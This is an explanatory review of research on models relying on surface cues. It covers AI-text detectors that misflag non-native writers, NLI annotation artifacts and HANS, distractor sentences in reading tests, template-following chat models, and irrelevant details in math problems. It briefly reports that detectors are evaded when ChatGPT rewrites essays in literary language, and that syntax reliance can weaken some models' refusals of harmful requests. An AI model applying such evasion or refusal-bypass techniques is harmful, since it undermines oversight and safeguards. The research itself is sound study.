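A language model generates text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next word and usually picking a likely one. Its prose therefore tends to be predictable, and many detectors look for predictability. The standard measure is perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, so a low value suggests that a machine wrote it. If a model assigns the *n* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, a text whose words each had a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of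 10.

People also write predictable prose, especially if they have a small vocabulary or follow a set form, so a detector that treats low perplexity as proof of a machine is using a spurious correlation. An image classifier can learn to recognize a cow by the animal instead of the grass, but a detector may have no better signal, because an ordinary essay need not contain any reliable sign of whether a person or a machine wrote it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) adds that a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source, whereas a detector returns only a verdict and a score, which nobody can check against evidence.

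### Essays by non-native writers

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors in March 2023, including GPTZero, Originality.AI and ZeroGPT. They used 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors labeled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as machine-written. All but two of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector, and the 18 flagged by all seven had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

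Besides the writers' first language, the two sets of essays differed in the writers' ages, the topics and the purpose of the essays, and preparing for a test may encourage stock phrases. The researchers therefore also had ChatGPT change the wording of the essays. When it improved the word choice in the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell to 11.8%. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their average share from 5.2% to 56.7%.

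These results are strong evidence that wording affects the verdict. The flags on the American essays are a less clear measure of false alarms, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays and a flag was partly correct. The detectors' verdicts on the TOEFL essays are harder to defend, because the detectors rated those essays as more human after a machine had reworked them.

Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools and was not among the seven companies or organizations tested, replied with its own figures. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin reported a significant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Other companies also set minimum lengths because their detectors are unreliable on short texts. Turnitin's reply is plausible, since an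 average over few words is noisy, but it relies on the company's test of its own product.

### Later tests with different results

*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native writers, the reverse of the English result. A detector that relied on perplexity would be more likely to flag the native writers' essays as AI-written. Grammatical mistakes may explain the difference, because an unexpected word ending makes a text less predictable.

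In the largest recent test in English, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic texts by non-native writers, each before and after a native speaker had edited it. The texts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three authors. They counted every flag on a text from 2018 to 2022 as a false positive, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. The table covers six of the detectors.

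| Detector | What it uses | Unedited texts flagged | Edited texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability of the words | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Entropy | Predictability of the words | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | Patterns learned from labeled examples | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Probability compared with similar wordings | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Patterns learned from labeled examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |
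| Binoculars | Predictability compared across two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The false-positive rates near 100% probably reflect thresholds that don't suit academic prose rather than a subtle bias. Binoculars almost never flagged human writing, but the test contained no texts known to be machine-written, and a detector that flagged nothing would have a false-positive rate of 0%.

Editing reduced the false alarms for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT, which would not be expected if clumsy English caused them. (Another set of figures in the paper puts the changes at −13.0 and +5.4 points.) The same edit can therefore make a text look more human to one detector and less human to another, although the author and the content stay the same. These results do not refute Liang and colleagues, because the editors changed much less than ChatGPT had. In a sample of the texts, the number of different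 words as a share of all words rose only from 0.407 to 0.412. Park and colleagues also had no native writers for comparison, so their results do not show whether non-native writers fare worse.

### Who bore the errors

The false alarms mainly affected gay and transgender people, others who write about them, speakers of African American English, and people writing in a second language. Anecdotal evidence suggests that detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for a machine's. These studies counted false alarms but did not follow individual writers, so they provide stronger evidence of unequal treatment by the software than of what happened to anyone afterward.

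The effect of a flag depends on how people use it. Dixon and colleagues compare a website that deletes every comment above a set score with one where moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones. A filter that reacts to the word "gay" suppresses discussion of gay people on the first site, but might get comments that use the word published sooner on the second.

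Perspective's errors also spread beyond comment sections. Google and DeepMind reported using it to remove toxic text from their language models' training data. Such a filter removes a disproportionate share of harmless writing by groups whose writing it flags too often, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models understand those groups less well. Researchers often used Perspective to score the models' output too, which could not reveal what the filter had wrongly removed.

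A student whose essay is wrongly flagged may be unable to clear their name by trying another detector, since all seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. Someone who does use AI can avoid detection fairly easily. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays, and the detectors flagged up to 100% of them. After they asked ChatGPT to rewrite the essays in more literary language, the detectors flagged at most 13%.

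## Reading tests that language models passed by surface cues

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers found that models that had scored well on reading tests were, like toxicity filters, reacting to words instead of meaning. The test they studied most is natural language inference, in which a model gets two sentences and has to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the first sentence says that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. A second sentence saying that at least three people are on the dock follows from the first. One saying that she sells the sticks to support her family does neither, because it could be true or false, and one saying that she takes no money for them contradicts the first. Some researchers thought a program would need human-level understanding of language to do this task perfectly.

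### How paid writers gave the answers away

The Stanford Natural Language Inference collection (SNLI) has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Its makers showed online workers the caption of a photograph and paid them to write three sentences: one that followed from the caption, one that contradicted it, and one that might be true. A later collection, MultiNLI, used the same method with letters, fiction, telephone calls and other kinds of text.

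People who write such sentences in bulk have good reason to use quick methods, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found signs of several. To write a sentence that followed from a caption, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To contradict a caption, they added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write a sentence that the caption left undecided, they added an adjective or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example caption had two dogs running through a field and the sample answers included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". "Animal", "outdoors" and purpose clauses all became clues to the right answer.

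Researchers call such clues annotation artifacts. Length was another, because sentences that followed from the caption tended to be short, and those it left undecided tended to be long. Some workers apparently wrote sentences that followed by deleting words from the caption. In SNLI, 8.8% of the sentences that followed from the caption used only words that appeared in it, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since workers wrote equal numbers of each kind, a sentence made up entirely of the caption's words followed from it about 96% of the time.

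### Classifiers that never saw the first sentence

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. The correct label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI it scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for that guess. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

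In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers that read only the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair. On six of ten collections, these did better than always guessing the most common label. Accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI and 86.6% on another collection, where the best published result from a model that read both sentences was 80.6%. They acknowledge that some of this success could come from knowledge of the world, since a reader can sometimes tell that a sentence is unlikely without any context. But that would not explain why a sentence's length or the word "nobody" helps predict the label.

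To find out whether ordinary models used such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test into questions their classifier had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong. The best of three leading models, all of which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the models relied on the clues. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have failed nearly all of the second group, so the 72.7% suggests that the models also used other information.

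In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), researchers removed the first sentence from MultiNLI questions. The scores of BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model fell to what they would get by always choosing the most common label. This does not show that the models ignore clues in the second sentence when both sentences are present, because they had been trained on pairs and a missing sentence may have pushed them toward a single answer.

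Removing the clues afterward is difficult. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in sentences of the other two kinds and becomes a clue to those. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to recreate part of SNLI, and classifiers that saw only the second sentences scored between 86% and 96%. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that one such classifier, trained on the human-written sentences, did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on the human ones (72%), apparently because GPT-4 had reproduced the workers' habits in a stronger form.

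*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a collection of sentence pairs on which classifiers do poorly when given only the second sentence. The collection was also much harder than earlier ones, and in two of its three rounds RoBERTa did little better with both sentences than with the second alone.

### The doctor and the actor

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a shortcut for judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, which is to answer "follows" whenever every word of the second also appears in the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the doctor, but not that the doctor paid the actor. Both conclusions use the same words, all of which appear in the original sentence, so the shortcut answers "follows" for both and gets the second one wrong.

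Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage a model from assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This rule applies to 2,419 of the training examples and gives the right answer for 2,158 of them, or 89%. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can get them right by learning another shortcut, about negation. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training examples that clearly encourage a model to use word order.

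McCoy and colleagues built a shifted test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. In every pair the second sentence uses only words from the first, but it follows in just half of them. The pairs come in three forms:

- **Word overlap:** the words may be in any order, as with the doctor and the actor.
- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but it was the doctor who danced.
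- **Constituent:** the second sentence is a complete clause of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not establish that the artist slept.

BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI questions. On HANS, depending on the form, it was right for 95% to 99% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first, but for only 4% to 16% of the pairs in which it did not. It scored 0% on the pairs of the second kind that were built like the example of the doctor and the actor. These results show that BERT answered "follows" almost every time, as it would if it relied on the shortcut. Its average accuracy over all six groups was therefore about 55%, close to what guessing would give. Three older models also answered "follows" almost every time.

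People find HANS difficult too, but they make different mistakes than the models do. The 95 online workers who passed an attention check averaged 76% accuracy and did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT had been able to distinguish subjects from objects in other tests, so McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. When they added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to the training set, an increase of about 8%, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI.

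Part of that improvement came from learning the templates. In one experiment, the researchers left out pairs with a passive first sentence and an active second sentence that follows from it ("The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors"), but kept similar pairs in which the second sentence does not follow. BERT then got every pair of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that a passive first sentence means "does not follow". BERT also improved on a separate collection of sentence pairs about comparisons. Where the second sentence did not follow, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

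### A distracting sentence about a quarterback

Shared words also misled models that answer questions about a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested such models on questions about Wikipedia articles, where every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. One paragraph states that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A leading model answered correctly, but when Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, it answered "Jeff Dean".

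Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test. A program drafted these sentences by changing the names and numbers in a question, inventing an answer and turning the result into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and rejected sentences that conflicted with the right answer. For each question, Jia and Liang used the approved sentence that lowered the model's score most. The average score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit for answers sharing words with the correct one.

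Choosing the worst of several attempts exaggerates the effect, and it also lowered people's scores, from 92.6 to 79.5. Adding one approved sentence chosen at random is a fairer test, and in that test people lost 3.4 points while the models lost 29 on average. Since the question and the right answer stayed the same, this is good evidence that the models were looking for the sentence that most resembled the question. That method usually works in an ordinary paragraph, because few paragraphs contain a second sentence so similar to the question.

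### Arguments and the word "not"

In 2019 BERT came close to human performance on a test of argument comprehension. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the model must pick the assumption that connects them. For "You should take an umbrella, because it is raining", the choices might be "It is bad to get wet" and "It is good to get wet". Untrained people averaged about 80%. Niven and Kao (2019) report in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* that BERT's best run scored 77%, although nobody had given it the everyday knowledge the questions seemed to require.

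The strongest single clue was the word "not". In 64% of all the questions it appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was right 61% of the time. In the test set, that assumption was right only 52% of the time, so BERT could not have scored 77% by looking for "not" alone, although retellings sometimes suggest it did. Niven and Kao found many weaker clues, including "is", "do" and "are", and BERT apparently combined them. Shown only the two assumptions, without the claim or reason, it still scored 71%.

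Niven and Kao account for the remaining six points by adding up small gains from showing BERT the reason or the claim alone. That sum is weak evidence, because it combines the best scores from separate sets of 20 runs whose results varied widely. Their next test gives much stronger evidence. For every question, they added a copy with the opposite claim, which made the previously wrong assumption the right one. Any rule that considers only the assumptions now scores exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The training set had only 1,210 questions, so the result doesn't establish what BERT could learn from more.

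These experiments used research models, and the papers report no harm to users. But surface cues had inflated the test scores, which led researchers to overestimate their progress.

### Chat models on the same tests

Most of this evidence concerns small models. A much-cited 2024 survey has "large language models" in its title but concentrates on models such as BERT, with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Chat models are far larger, and people usually give them instructions instead of fine-tuning them for each test.

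In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests that includes 3,000 HANS pairs of each form and 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI questions. The table gives the models' scores when prompted without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, next to BERT's earlier results on the full HANS test. The last three columns cover only pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first.

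| Model | Ordinary questions | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5% | 96.8% | 39.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 no longer made the mistake about the doctor and the actor. It averaged about 90% across all six groups of HANS pairs, between the online workers' 76% and the linguists' 97%. Llama 3 70B still treated almost any complete clause in the first sentence as true, even when that sentence began with "unless". Some of the remaining errors are subtle. For example, one model accepted that a judge who "knew the lawyer thanked the actor" must have known the lawyer, a mistake a hurried human reader might also make.

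Another part of Shortcut Suite adds a clause such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence of MultiNLI questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradicts" more often, as it would if it associated negation with contradiction. But the oddness of the added clauses may explain a good part of the drop, because accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when the researchers instead inserted phrases such as "red is red" five times, with no negation.

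### What the prompt changed

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether worked examples in the prompt helped. With three examples from MultiNLI, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 38.7% on word-overlap pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, and rose from 69.5% to 93.3% on pairs where it did. The examples mainly led GPT-3.5 to label more pairs as "follows". Examples from HANS worked better. Averaged over both kinds of pair, they raised accuracy compared with no examples from 77% to 88% on word overlap, from 58% to 69% on subsequences and from 54% to 59% on constituents. These averages do not support the researchers' statement that GPT-3.5 still did worse with HANS examples than with none.

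Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped, but less than the headline figures suggest. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 11.1% to 71.6% on constituent pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, but fell from 83.9% to 48.5% on those where it did. GPT-4's score rose from 80.0% to 94.0% on constituent pairs but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on subsequence pairs.

The paper's claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts depends on the prompt in the same way. With worked examples, the three Llama 2 models became less accurate as size increased, scoring 75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6% on word-overlap pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. Without examples, the largest model did at least as well as the smallest on all three forms.

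It is unclear where chat models learned these shortcuts, since Yuan and colleagues did not train them on the task. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models*, argue that such models memorize which cues go with which answers in a particular task. That could happen if their training data included public test collections.

### Newer models

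Developers have since replaced all the chat models in the table, so these scores are not direct evidence about current ones. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) ran a related test on 14 models, including some newer ones. It gave them 160 short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. A model using a shortcut would accept conclusions that sound true. Six models scored above 95%, but the average over all 14 was 81.7%, so some did much worse. For three of the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, the verdicts matched the believability of the conclusion about as often as chance would predict, as expected if they ignored believability. The arguments do not test word overlap, so success on them does not rule out the errors that HANS measures.

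Small current models can still learn the overlap rule from skewed data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters each on MultiNLI examples, 99% of which fitted a looser form of the rule. Llama 3.2 scored 95.8% on questions that fitted the rule and 81.1% on a balanced set, while Gemma 3 scored 93.7% and 82.3%. Both did far better on the balanced set than they would have by using the overlap rule alone.

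Singh also tried a training penalty meant to separate a model's internal signals for overlap from those for the right answer. It raised accuracy on the balanced questions to 90.2% for Llama and 91.3% for Gemma. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in each of four comparisons, two of them on a different task. Each comparison used a single random seed, so other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the method.

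## Chat models that follow the form of a question

Each reading test covered a single task, and its cues came from the habits of the people who wrote the questions. Chat models receive all kinds of requests, so a cue that misled them widely would have to occur across many tasks. The grammatical form of a request is one candidate. Questions about where a city is tend to share a sentence structure that differs from the one used in requests to classify a tweet. A model could learn to choose the type of answer based on the form of the request and rely less on what the words mean.

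*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tested this idea. It describes the form of a sentence by its syntactic template, a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template but makes no sense, and a trained model still answered "France". This is weak evidence on its own, because the word "Paris" suggests France in almost any sentence.

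### One sentence pattern for each kind of fact

The main experiment used OLMo-2, a family of openly released language models, in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia. The examples covered 17 kinds of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, and each kind always used the same template. The wording was deliberately vague so that it would not give away the subject. For instance, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, instead of being located there.

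The models then had to supply the missing name at the end of such sentences. Some test sentences used the wording from training, some kept the template but replaced the words with synonyms, opposites or random words, and some paraphrased the sentence in a new structure. The researchers also swapped templates between subject areas, for example by asking for a place's country in the template that had always been used for genres. In each table cell, the first figure is the accuracy with the fact's own template, and the second is the accuracy with a borrowed one.

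| Wording of the sentence | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Opposites | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

With the wording from training, borrowing the template lowered accuracy from 92–94% to 40–51%. The researchers repeated the experiment on versions of the three models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and accuracy fell by an average of 51 points across all six models. The largest models lost about as much accuracy as the smallest.

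This is clear evidence that the models had linked phrasing to kinds of fact, but it is less clear that the link was a mistake, because the vague wording gave little other indication of which fact to supply. One test sentence read "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", a pattern that had been paired in training with facts about what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province" instead of the expected "Spain". A person who had studied the same 21,606 examples might well have done the same. As with the stars and moons, the researchers planted the cue, so the result does not show how often such cues occur in ordinary training data.

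The nonsense sentences also suggest that the models learned to react to particular words and phrases as well as to the sentence pattern. With random words in the fact's own template, the models were right only 13% to 24% of the time, so the Paris example isn't typical. If parts of speech alone determined the answers, nonsense in the fact's own template should have worked better than nonsense in a borrowed one, but it didn't in any of the six models.

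The high scores with opposites are hard to interpret for a different reason. In the "opposite" version of the country sentence, a place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. Lacking a detachment is close to having an association, so a model that answered correctly may not have ignored the meaning.

### GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models whose training they had not controlled. They took tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of training examples made by inserting texts into a fixed set of request templates. One task is to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral, and another is natural language inference, which HANS also tests.

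For each text, the researchers tried all the templates. If the model answered correctly with a template, they presumed it had learned that template for the subject area and counted the template as "in-domain". They counted the others as "cross-domain". They then rewrote the templates with synonyms and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Tweets, in-domain | Tweets, cross-domain | Sentence pairs, in-domain | Sentence pairs, cross-domain |
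|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

GPT-4o also lost 43 points on a task about summarizing news articles and 16 points on one that required common sense.

Much of this drop could come from how the researchers sorted the templates. Suppose a model is unsure about a tweet and labels it correctly with six templates out of ten, for reasons unrelated to its training on FlanV2. Replacing a few words with synonyms will leave most of its answers unchanged, so the six "in-domain" templates will score well and the other four badly. The researchers also left out every text that the model had answered correctly with all the templates, which removed cases where wording made no difference. The drops are good evidence that wording affects the answers, but weak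 evidence that the models had learned to link templates with subject areas. A better test would sort the templates by whether they accompanied the task in the training data, rather than by the model's answers.

The samples may also have been very small. GPT-4o's four in-domain scores on tweets are all multiples of one sixteenth, and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one fourteenth. If the groups had 16 and 14 items, the fall from 69% to 36% would be from 11 right answers out of 16 to 5 out of 14, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Llama 4 Maverick's scores on tweets are consistent with groups of only six and nine items.

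Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 "speculative" because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. Of the four models, only OLMo-2 7B is known to have trained on it, and even its results don't closely match their description of a model that relies on syntax. They expect such a model to do well on nonsense in a familiar template, but OLMo-2 labeled only 15% of the tweets and 33% of the sentence pairs correctly on these prompts. Picking one of the three labels at random would be right about 33% of the time.

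The evidence about Llama 4 Maverick is weaker still. The abstract lists it among the models with the fault, but in the discussion of its results, the researchers attribute its steady scores on sentence pairs to memorization. A model that understood the requests would also have kept its score when the researchers used synonyms.

GPT-4o was in everyday use at the time, but these results all come from test prompts. Shaib and colleagues also report that relying on syntax can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests. They did not test reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to MIT, where some of the researchers work, they want to test those next and find out whether training data with more varied sentence patterns would help.

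### The five small kiwis

By convention, the numbers in a school arithmetic problem are meant to be used. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested what happens when a number is irrelevant. The researchers, most of them at Apple, started with GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, and added to each problem a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. They called the result GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

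In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. It also fell significantly for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model and one of the strongest in the test. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to turn statements into operations whatever the context, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. They concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. As a shortcut, this replaces the intended feature, how the quantities relate, with a spurious correlation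 between certain phrases and certain operations.

A more charitable reading is that the models made a reasonable guess about what the question meant. Readers generally expect a stated fact to matter, and someone who mentions five undersized kiwis may be hinting that they don't count. Mirzadeh and colleagues give this reading some support by suggesting that the problems in the models' training data contained only necessary information. But the rule that every number in a problem matters holds in the training data and not in general, so this reading makes the mistake more understandable but doesn't show that the models followed the right rule.

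Worked examples partly test whether the models had only misjudged what was expected of them. If so, examples with irrelevant statements should have corrected them. The researchers put eight such examples in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the extra statement. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. Eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant statement, did not help those models either. But these examples greatly helped some models that were weaker on ordinary problems, so the paper's claim that examples cannot fix this failure is too broad.

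### What the extra statement does inside the model

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built a new version. For each type of problem, a language model proposed three irrelevant statements, and the researchers chose one that was plausible but did not affect the answer. They also wrote a control version with a neutral statement of the same length that contained the same numbers. Another set of problems added a relevant statement that required one more step of calculation. The tested models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

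| Added statement | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, with the same numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Relevant, requiring another step | 91.2% | 76.1% |
| Irrelevant but distracting | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Llama lost 17 points with the distracting statement but only about 5 with the neutral one, so an unused number alone explains less than a third of the loss. Most of the loss came from what the distracting statement seemed to imply. Both models also did much better with a statement that required another calculation than with one that required nothing, as one would expect if they treated every fact as necessary to the answer. A third model, Qwen 2.5 14B, showed the same pattern, losing 16 points with the distracting statement, 4 with the relevant one and 2 with the neutral one.

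Qu and Gomes then looked for where in the model the mistake arises. Llama 3.3 70B processes text in 80 successive layers, each of which transforms the lists of numbers that represent the words. They took problems that the model got right with the neutral statement and wrong with the distracting one. As the model processed the distracting version, they replaced the numbers for the problem text at one layer with those from the neutral version, and measured how far this shifted the model toward its behavior on the neutral version.

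The replacement had its full effect up to layer 22, but only about 10% of the effect remained by layer 36, so by then the model had already drawn the information it uses from the distracting statement. Separate experiments on ordinary problems suggest that the model uses the same layers to determine which operations to perform. It strips away names and story details before that point and puts in the specific numbers at about layer 40.

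The researchers also identified 297 attention heads in this range that affected whether the model used the distracting statement. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one word's position to another's.) On problems the model normally solved, switching off all 297 reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%, while switching off 297 random heads from other layers reduced it to 98%. Two annotators who did not know which heads were off read a sample of the failed solutions. They agreed that 91% of the failures caused by switching off the identified heads involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% for the random heads.

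Doubling the output of the 134 heads that pushed against using the irrelevant statement corrected 51% of the problems the model had failed. Doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19%, so part of that gain was not specific to the chosen heads. Doubling the heads that pushed toward using the statement also helped, correcting 33%. Qu and Gomes attribute this to their method of choosing heads, which measures only one direct effect of each head, whereas doubling a head's output changes all of its effects. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these heads are involved in planning the calculation than that the two groups have opposite roles.

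Qu and Gomes conclude that distraction corrupts one stage of an otherwise orderly process and does not reveal a general breakdown of reasoning. Their results make it harder to defend the strongest form of the 2024 conclusion, that models only imitate solutions they have seen. But a model could still choose its operations by reacting to phrases such as "smaller than average", and then carry them out in an orderly way. This shortcut would act at the same stage where Qu and Gomes found the error.

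The models they tested date from 2024 and are not reasoning models. The original study included two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, but OpenAI has since replaced both, so the study's results are mainly of historical interest. They don't show how often a reasoning model released in 2026 would subtract the small kiwis.

### Accuracy that depends on how common the answer is

The form of the answer, like the form of the question, can mislead a model. Chat models begin as programs that predict the next word of internet text, a task called autoregression, in which a common continuation is more often right than a rare one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that the models would still favour common answers in tasks where they shouldn't. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, many of them mechanical, such as decoding a simple cipher or reversing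 a list of words. A fixed procedure gives the one right answer to each mechanical task, so how often people write that answer should not matter.

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on how probable the correct answer was. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones.

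*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a Bayesian analysis leads to the same prediction. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second how common the answer is in general. If a model could decode a cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, and the second factor could not change the result. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the model decodes imperfectly and the right answer fits only 20 times better than a fluent near miss. If the near miss is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the model will give it 5 times the probability of the right answer. A person reading a smudged letter also relies on what is common, and this usually helps. It does harm when the right answer is unusual, because the resulting mistake may look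 like an ordinary sentence.

How common the task was also affected GPT-4's accuracy. One cipher, long used online to hide film endings and puzzle answers, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Moving the letters 12 places is no harder, but the 13-place version is over 100 times more common in internet text. Given the same sentence in both ciphers, GPT-4 correctly decoded the 13-place version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

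The same contrast appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The researchers chose tasks on which they expected the models to struggle, so these accuracies do not represent everyday use. The prompts also contain no single cue that someone could delete, unlike a photo of a mole with ink beside it. The models prefer common text because of the main task they were trained on, and this preference is useful for most requests.

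### The same tests on a reasoning model

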